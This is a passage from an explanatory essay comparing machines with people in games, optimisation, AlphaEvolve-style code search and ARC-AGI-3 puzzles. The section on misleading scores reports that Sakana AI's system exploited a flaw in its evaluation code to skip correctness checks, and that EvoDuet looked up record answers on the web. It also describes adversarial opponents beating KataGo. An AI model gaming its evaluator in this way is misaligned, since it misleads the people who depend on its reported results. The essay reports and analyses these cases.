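| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 6 games | 2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 5 games | 4 wins, 1 loss |
| 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus | Four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 hands | Won 0.147 big blinds per hand |
| 2019 | Six-player no-limit poker | Pluribus | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 hands | Won about 0.048 big blinds per hand |
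| 2024 | Fog of War chess | Obscuro | Top-ranked player | 20 games | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| 2025 | Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 20 games | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| 2026 | Generals.io | Unnamed | Two strongest players | 256 and 50 games | 189–67 and 32–18 |

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is weak evidence by itself, because IBM's machine won by a single game and Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with another program. The results became one-sided only around 2005, when the machine Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ points to ½. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 a year later, and top players mostly stopped playing such matches on equal terms.

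DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, and Obscuro scored 16–4 in a form of chess where players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. Both scored 80%, but Obscuro's result is stronger evidence of superiority because its match was longer. If no game is drawn, two equal players will produce a result at least as lopsided as 4–1 in 37.5% of five-game matches, but one at least as lopsided as 16–4 in only about 1.2% of twenty-game matches. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), which describes Obscuro, treats the program's result as conclusive for that reason. The evidence for AlphaGo's superiority comes partly from its successors, which in 2017 won 60 online games in a row against professionals and then beat the world's top-ranked player 3–0.

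Luck matters far more in poker, so those matches lasted thousands of hands. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, finished about $1.77 million ahead in play money, less than two years after the university's previous program lost to professionals. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus won by less, and the size of its lead is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.025 big blinds per hand. It won at six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything because several opponents' choices can together hurt a player who follows one.

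Machines took longer to reach expert level at Stratego than at any other classic board game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of over 10³³ possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that reached that level. The Decoder reported that it won 42 of 50 online games against people, but the very best players were still better.

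Ataraxos surpassed them with a method that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). One part of the program is trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program generates several likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates how the candidate moves would play out against each one, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that do well on average. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier attempts cost millions.

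Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, had three weeks during the match to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him. A former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program, but it still took 85% of the points. It then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

### How big is the gap?

The Elo system converts scores like these into rating differences. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's, the player's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)). Obscuro's 80% corresponds to a lead of 241 points, since 10^(−241/400) is about 0.25, and 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8.

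Magnus Carlsen reached the highest official human chess rating, 2882, in 2014. Recent versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, are rated about 3650 on CCRL, a list maintained by volunteers. Under the Elo formula, that 768-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(768/400)), or about 1.2%. In a hundred games he could expect roughly two draws and 98 losses.

The calculation has a flaw, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other programs. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. Only games between people and programs can link the two scales, and strong players now hardly ever play strong programs in serious games. But the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the program ratings are 200 points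 too high, Carlsen's expected score rises only to 3.7%.

Expected score also counts each draw as half a point, so it is not the chance of winning. Chinook's one win and 31 draws in 1995 gave it 16.5 points out of 32, or 51.6%, equivalent to a lead of 11 rating points. In a thousand-game chess match that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 26 times as often as it lost, but its score was only 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 52 rating points. When good play usually leads to a draw, a much more accurate player may have only a small rating lead.

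Go players can measure a gap in strength by letting the weaker side start with extra stones. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program, with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026) that he won 2–1. Most experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested he might need six stones.

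Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). If he meant 10% in each game, his chance of winning at least two of the three was 2.8%, so he was probably too pessimistic. Afterwards he said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. Before the match, he had said that nobody can currently beat a top program in an even game, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

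Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* estimates that two stones are worth roughly 18 points. Shin won his games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up about 14 points in one and 7 in the other, although a player who is comfortably ahead may give away points to stay safe.

The format may also have made Shin look stronger relative to KataGo than he was. KataGo learnt mostly by playing opponents as good as itself, and such an opponent would not waste a two-stone lead. A human teacher giving stones sets traps and complicates the game, but Shin noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks even when behind. The match therefore suggests that KataGo was about two stones stronger under these conditions, though three games are too few for a more exact estimate. Before machines overtook them, professionals used to say that the best of them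 would need a handicap of about three stones against God, meaning a perfect player.

### Speed or judgement

Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second, far more than any person could. Later programs are evidence that machines don't win by speed alone.

| Program | Positions examined per second | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Up to 200 million | Rules that engineers and grandmasters tuned |
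| Stockfish, in the 2018 match | About 60 million | Rules that programmers tuned |
| AlphaZero, in the 2018 match | About 60,000 | A neural network trained by self-play |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions, by doing more computation on each one. Its neural network, a large set of numbers tuned by training, estimated which side was winning and which moves were worth examining, and the program searched further only along those moves. This kind of search is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The result shows that better judgement can replace examining a very large number of positions, but AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computing power, because it ran on special chips that did an enormous amount of arithmetic per position.

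The Go program KataGo can evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, but it may need far fewer to play at a superhuman level. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold at about 64 steps of search per move. A professional with enough time might consider that many possibilities, so at that setting most of KataGo's advantage must come from how well it evaluates them.

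In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind removed the search altogether. They trained a network on ten million chess games in which Stockfish had scored the available moves. The network rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without considering the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, partly because it sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning.

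That network could play without searching because it had been trained on the results of Stockfish's searches. Much of its judgement comes from those earlier calculations, just as a grandmaster's intuition comes partly from years of analysis. Search also adds a great deal to a network that already judges well. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, was rated 3,055 on DeepMind's own scale when it played by its network alone, and 5,185 with search. Today's strongest chess programs combine neural networks with search. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020 and still examines millions of positions a second.

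### From amateur to champion

Draughts, chess and Go programs all took decades to go from the level of weak human players to beating the best. As late as 1998, a strong amateur gave one of the best Go programs a 29-stone head start and won. Progress was faster in quiz shows. According to AI Impacts, IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of weaker *Jeopardy!* champions to beating the best.

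Most of those decades went into inventing methods and waiting for faster computers. Once a good method existed, a new program could cover the same range of skill very quickly. AlphaZero started from random moves, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours each, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

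That speed depended on a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 special chips to generate practice games, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. AlphaZero learnt quickly but needed far more games than a person does, which fits Griffiths's point that people are good at learning from little data.

Hardware costs have since fallen. Generals.io is an online war game in which players can see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics chips. The trained program won the matches in the table and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play.

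### People improved too

Human champions learnt quickly from machines, so they had not already been playing as well as a brain can. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of moves had changed little for decades, then rose noticeably after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better.

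That study used a program to rate play, so players who copied the style of programs would score well. This matters little if the moves it rates highest are in fact stronger, as the program's results against people suggest.

Some of the change in human play may have begun before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how closely parts of the board depend on one another. They placed an extra stone at random, recorded the change in KataGo's forecast of who would control each area, and checked which areas changed together. By this measure, professional games were about equally complex from 1980 to 2007. Complexity rose from 2008, when programs had improved but were still far weaker than professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level since.

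Beginners' games and random moves also score highly on this measure of complexity, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while programs seem to keep their error rates low. They conclude that people have learnt to enter more complicated positions but still find them hard to handle.

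Shin Jin-seo won partly because of this training. In the second game he followed a sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake. Programs had introduced this type of sequence. The professional player Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone start.

In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether chess players could learn ideas from a machine. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that influenced its choices but did not appear in human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. The sample was tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

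People's brains did not change between 2015 and 2025, so the earlier Go professionals were playing below what a human brain can do. Some of the gap between people and machines in Go therefore came from missing knowledge. A decade of study has improved that knowledge, but this alone has not closed the gap.

### Human–computer chess teams

For some years a person and a program together were stronger at chess than either alone. Kasparov promoted the idea in 1998 with a match in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov could both consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. The computers prevented tactical mistakes on both sides, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

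An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov credited the way they worked with their programs. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position, and where to make it search deeper. Programs of that period still misjudged some long-term plans, and a person could correct those errors.

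Those errors became rarer as programs improved. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 500 moves and its human partner overrules it five times. Even if the partner catches the mistake, the other four changes replace good moves with moves that are probably worse. To be useful, the partner needs to know when the program is wrong, which takes more than being a good player. Sources don't agree on when people stopped adding strength in ordinary play, but by the later 2010s a strong program alone was generally at least as good as one with a human partner.

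Correspondence chess may be a partial exception. Its rules let players use computers, and games last for months, so people can still decide which lines deserve days of analysis. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This could mean that programs play close to perfectly given enough time, which would leave little for people or better programs to add, but nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play.

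### Where superhuman programs fail

A program can be far better than people on average and still lose in ways that an amateur would not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that specially trained opponents could beat KataGo most of the time. The opponents played badly by normal standards, but won because their unusual play led KataGo into positions that it completely misjudged. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and apparently none of its many users had exploited this weakness before.

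Repairs have only partly worked. Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo trained on examples of the problem, a version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different type of neural network. The first two kinds learnt to beat the opponents they had trained against, but all three still lost to new opponents trained against them. One new opponent beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched for much longer than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Nobody appears to have published a repair since then that works against new opponents.

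Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily learn to recognise the positions involved, and that a human expert can beat the programs in the same way. Professionals who try to play good Go still lose to the programs in games without a handicap. But the weakness shows that KataGo is well short of perfect play, because a perfect player would not have it. It is therefore possible to play Go better than the best machines and the best people do, and in a few kinds of position people play better than the machines.

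### What makes games easier for machines

Games suit machines for reasons that have little to do with how hard the games are for people. The rules are fixed and complete, so the problem needs no interpretation. But a change in the rules can require a lot of new training. When DeepMind worked with Kramnik on nine chess variants in 2020, it trained AlphaZero again for each one, whereas a grandmaster can play a sensible game of a new variant after a minute's explanation.

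Games also supply a score that nobody can dispute. The only feedback Straka and colleagues gave their program was whether it had won or lost each game, and that was enough because it could play so many. Their simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one chip. Sokota and colleagues expect methods like theirs to work on many practical decisions, provided someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Warehouse layouts and some kinds of scheduling meet that condition fairly well, but a negotiation between two governments does not, because it happens only once and nobody can write down exactly how the other side will respond.

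## Optimisation programs at work and in automated discovery

Delivery routes, timetables and packing plans have a definite score, so programs can search for good ones much as they search for good moves in chess or Go. For some of these problems, a program can also prove that no better answer exists, which no program has yet done for either game.

### How a program proves that an answer is the best

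The usual method is *branch and bound*. The program divides the possible answers into groups, calculates a limit on how good any answer in each group could be, and discards a group if its limit doesn't beat the best answer found so far.

Suppose a bag can carry 10 kilograms, and the aim is to pack the most valuable load from four items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
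| A | 7 kg | £14 | £2.00 |
| B | 5 kg | £9 | £1.80 |
| C | 5 kg | £8 | £1.60 |
| D | 3 kg | £4 | £1.33 |

A program that follows the value-per-kilogram rule will pack A and then D, for a total of £18. To find out whether any load beats £18, it solves an easier version of the problem in which it may cut items into pieces. The best load is then all of A and three-fifths of B, worth £19.40. Allowing cuts only adds options, so no load of whole items can be worth more than that. But £19 might still be possible, so the program splits the loads into those without B and those with it.

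| Group of loads | Most it could be worth, with cutting | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| All loads | 14 + 3/5 × 9 = £19.40 | Splits on B |
| Without B | 14 + 3/5 × 8 = £18.80 | Discards the group |
| With B | 9 + 5/7 × 14 = £19.00 | Splits on A |
| With B and A | Too heavy | Discards the group |
| With B, without A | 9 + 8 = £17.00 | Discards the group |

Every item is worth a whole number of pounds, so a limit of £18.80 means £18 at most. A and D are worth £18 together and no group can beat that, so they are the best load. With four items, the program could have checked all 16 selections, but 60 items allow more than a billion billion. Discarding a single group may then rule out most of those selections.

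In routing, lower scores are better, so the program needs a lower limit on the length of any route. It gives each link between two stops a number from 0 to 1, and requires the numbers at each stop to add up to two, for one arrival and one departure. The numbers can be fractions, as if half a traveller could take each of two roads. The shortest such arrangement is quick to calculate and can't be longer than the shortest real route. The program then adds rules that every real route satisfies. For example, the links joining any group of stops to the rest must total at least two, because a traveller has to enter the group and leave it. Each rule can raise the lower limit, and when new rules stop helping, the program branches.

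### Travelling-salesman records

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used an early form of this method in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 49 American cities, and their proof was short enough to check by hand. The best-known modern result is the shortest tour of 85,900 points, which came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that the computation took more than 136 years of processor time.

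Nearly all of that time was spent on the proof. LKH, a program written by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, had already found a tour of the optimal length by repeatedly exchanging a few links to improve the tour. LKH can't guarantee that its tours are optimal, so nobody knew this one was until the proof was complete. Few people could repeat such a long computation, so Applegate and colleagues published a 32-megabyte file of evidence and a short program that checks it. The check took about 569 hours on one processor.

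The 85,900-point tour is no longer the largest by number of stops.

| Tour | Stops | How good the tour is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 85,900 | Proven shortest |
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | Proven shortest |
| Nearby stars | 109,399 | Proven shortest |
| Towns and cities of the world | 1,904,711 | At most 0.0471% too long |
| Stars in the Milky Way | 1,331,906,450 | At most 0.38% too long |

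The Korean tour is the largest solved on a real road map. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives its length as 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds of walking, and no other order of stops would shorten that estimate by even one second. An hour after he received the data, Helsgaun had found a tour within 0.09% of the best, and he found an optimal one the next day. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the project took three months and about 44 years of processor time. The team switched between methods, tested new rules and changed how the program branched as the work went on.

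The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a record for the world tour that Yuichi Nagata set in October 2025. His tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, only 44 metres shorter than the 2021 record. A lower limit from 2007 shows that no mind could shorten his tour by more than 3,538 kilometres, or about 0.05%. The possible saving may be much smaller, because even the shortest tour may be well above that limit. By comparison, volunteers in the laboratory drew routes through 20 dots that were 8.2% longer than the shortest possible route.

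The number of stops is a poor guide to difficulty. The star tour took 128 days of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*, while a tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* still lists a circuit problem with only 16,928 points as open, although the best tour found is just 12 units longer than the lower limit of 52,838.

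Practical constraints also make a problem harder. For example, a delivery company with several vans, each with limited room, must decide which van serves which customer. CVRPLib, an online library of such problems, has a standard set of 100 with up to 1,000 customers each. Only 61 of these problems have solutions that are proven optimal, though the library's maintainers think most of the best solutions found for the others are probably optimal too.

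### A proof that nobody can read

Search can also settle questions in pure mathematics. Three whole numbers form a *Pythagorean triple* if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could work out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

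Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek answered the question in 2016. They found a suitable colouring for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and proved that none exists for 1 to 7,825. The larger set has 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a figure with 2,356 digits, so a program could not try them one by one. Instead, they translated the problem into a logic puzzle with one true-or-false variable per number and split it into about a million smaller puzzles. In each one, colouring a few numbers forces the colours of others, until some triple has to be all red or all blue. The work took 800 processors about two days.

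The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to finish it. People trust the result because a separate, much simpler program checked every step. They can inspect that program and the translation of the problem into logic themselves.

The search settled Graham's question of whether such a colouring exists, through a calculation that no unaided person could have done. Some people will say that the computer only calculated, and they have a point. People did the creative part, including the translation and much of the work on how to split the puzzle. The proof also doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825 instead of some other number, and mathematicians usually want to learn something from a proof that they can use elsewhere. Finding a short explanation is a separate problem that remains unsolved. There may not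 be one, which would be a problem for Deutsch's view of people as universal explainers.

### AlphaEvolve

In all these cases, people wrote the search method. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that searches for better methods by having language models rewrite computer code. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an *evaluator*, which is code that scores any program the system produces.
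2. The system picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and gives them to a language model with their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The system adds promising programs to the database and returns to step 2.

This cycle may run thousands of times. Most of the language model's proposals can be useless, as long as it sometimes suggests an improvement, because the evaluator gives the useless ones low scores.

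For many mathematical problems, the system looked for a program to find the answer instead of looking for the answer directly. It gave each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. Early programs tended to make large improvements to a poor answer, and later ones made fine adjustments to a good one.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In one of the problems it improved, the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 equal spheres all touching a central one of the same size, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593.

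AlphaEvolve's most widely reported result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four grids ordinarily takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. The saving grows when a program treats a large grid as a four-by-four grid of smaller grids and applies the method again at each level. After ten levels, the new method uses 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Some older methods also use fewer than 49, but they can't be repeated in this way. AlphaEvolve's method relied on complex numbers, but within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that uses 48 multiplications without them.

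### Less than one per cent of Google's computers

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its data centres, where a scheduler assigns each job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so a bad assignment wastes capacity.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs two processors and four gigabytes of memory. On a machine with four processors and eight gigabytes free, it would use half of each, and the score is −3. On a machine with four processors and 40 gigabytes free, it would use half the processors but only a tenth of the memory, and the score is −5.8. The job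 therefore goes to the first machine, where it would use equal shares of the free processors and memory.

Google tested the formula in a simulator, then on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used, and finally in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. That much capacity is valuable to a company of Google's size, but it is a small improvement on a rule that engineers had already tuned. Google measured the figure itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check.

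Other savings were larger. AlphaEvolve made one piece of code used in training Google's Gemini language models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The total fell so little because most of the training time went on other things, as one would expect from Thorstad's slowest-part argument. AlphaEvolve also simplified a chip circuit, but Google's ordinary design software independently found the same simplification.

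People still chose the problems and set up the searches. Google's engineers chose to treat scheduling as a packing problem with two resources, built the simulator and selected the data. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve improved on, and advised on how to present them to the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

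### How much of the credit belongs to the search?

Researchers soon matched or beat several of AlphaEvolve's records.

| Problem | Aim | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50286 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |

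The result for the uncertainty inequality, a problem about waves, comes from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), who asked whether systems like AlphaEvolve need to be so complicated. Their simplest alternative was to ask a language model for many programs and keep the best. Another was to show the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully and ask for more. On a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems. It did much worse on the 11-dimensional spheres, where it reached 438, but AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert advice.

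Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the uncertainty problem so that programs could search a wider range of answers. All three methods they tested reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had improved the old record by 0.0002, and the new formulation gained another 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. It reached its best circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them. These results suggest that the people who set up the problems contributed a good share of the achievement.

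Researchers still use AlphaEvolve's problems as a standard test for newer systems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training its language model while it works on a single problem. The system produced the 1.50286 in the table, for a problem about how low the peak can be when a curve is combined with itself. Its curve has 30,000 steps, compared with 1,319 in AlphaEvolve's. The system made no progress on the circles, where results from several methods now agree to about four decimal places. *SMCEvolve* (2026) uses ten of the problems and gives a score of 1.0 for tying AlphaEvolve. *ExpEvolve* (October 2026) uses nine to test a system designed to reuse what it learnt from earlier attempts.

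Agreement among similar programs is weaker evidence than a proof. AlphaEvolve has no equivalent of the lower limit in routing, so it has no test for when to stop. Mathematicians have proved that the answer to the curve problem is at least 1.28, well below the current record of 1.50286. The best possible curve may be slightly or much better than that record.

### When a better score is not a better answer

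Branch and bound, the colouring proof and AlphaEvolve all depend on a scoring function that takes little computing to run, is exact, and is hard to satisfy in unintended ways. A program can measure a tour by adding up distances, and a wrong total is easy to detect. AlphaEvolve can use slower tests, of around 100 hours of computing per candidate, but Novikov and colleagues say it cannot handle problems that need experiments by hand.

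Inexact scores can mislead a search even when nothing is wrong with the test. Suppose 100 programs each have a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly, and all are tested on 30 questions. The luckiest will typically score about 80%, so a search that keeps the top scorer will select a program that was lucky, not one that is better than the rest. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in systems that design ways of using a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs did worse on new questions, and all of them did worse than a simple method that has the model answer several times and takes the most common answer.

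Searching harder also makes it more likely that a program will find a flaw in the scoring function. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and an automatic scorer to speed up code for graphics chips, and reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers tried the code and found that one of the supposedly fast programs was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check for correct answers and get high scores by skipping work they were supposed to do.

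Whether other cases count as flaws depends on what the task was meant to be. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works. On the 26-circle problem, its searches included requests for the exact coordinates of the record packing and for the program that had produced a high score. A copy is enough for someone who just needs a good packing. But if the aim is to find out whether a machine can discover one, a copied answer is no evidence that it can, even though it earns the same score.

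## General-purpose AI on unfamiliar puzzles, long tasks and open mathematics

Most of the programs described so far play one game or solve one kind of problem, and people gave them the rules and the scoring function. The main objection to the argument for superhuman machines is that being better at this kind of search need not make a machine better at anything else. The most direct evidence on this question comes from general-purpose AI models, which companies train once and offer for all kinds of tasks, from writing code to answering medical questions.

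### Does skill at search carry over?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is a collection of abilities, not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet no scale ranks squirrels, parrots and octopuses by intelligence. Kelly also cites the engineering rule that an all-purpose tool does each job worse than a specialised one would, and he expects the same of minds.

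The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines, and vice versa. In a 1998 passage quoted in Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), he pictures human abilities as a landscape that water is slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving are the foothills, and walking, hand–eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Moravec's explanation is that people are strong in whatever has long mattered for survival. If he is right, a machine's success at chess or theorem-proving is weak evidence about how machines will do on the peaks. Still, he expected the water to cover the peaks within another half-century.

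Others state the objection as a balance, in which people are better at one task for every task that machines do better. Kelly comes close to this when he writes that machines will exceed us in many ways but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them with two centuries of industrial machinery, in which some machines can outrun or outlift any person but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

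That comparison describes the past well but is a poor basis for prediction. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* recalls earlier claims that no machine would ever invent a logical proof or beat a top-ranked Go professional, both of which were wrong. It accepts only two such claims, that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute what Turing's universal machine cannot. Both limits apply to people too, so neither identifies a task that people can do and machines cannot. Still, a run of failed predictions does not prove that the next one will fail. Counting tasks doesn't settle much either, because the total depends on how finely the tasks are divided.

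Yampolskiy points out that Kelly's engineering rule applies better to a penknife than to a computer, which can store thousands of specialised programs and run whichever one suits the problem. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to such a machine, despite Yampolskiy's claim that it would not, because the rule for choosing a program is itself part of a search method. Choosing well is also difficult, because the machine has to recognise the kind of problem.

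Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not one quantity and that it may run into bottlenecks, but they point out that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it does not show that machines have a similar lead over people or will get one. To find that out, researchers have to test machines on tasks that nobody prepared them for.

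### Puzzles without instructions

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. It did not select them for skill at puzzles and paid each one $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. People can solve all the games, though not everyone solved every game they tried. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes players who gave up, so it represents an ordinary successful player,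 and the best players needed fewer actions.

A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember between turns. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer to preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize treats results from the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies.

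| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | Spring 2026 | About 0.5% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Summer 2026 | 7.8% | No score |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 30.16% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

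The difference between Astra's two scores seems to come mostly from memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning switched off, well above its best Standard score with reasoning at the maximum. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noticed something similar in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its harness, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

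People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fair to let a model do the same when we test whether it can match them. The Standard harness better tests how well a model decides what to write down, and Astra was clearly worse at that.

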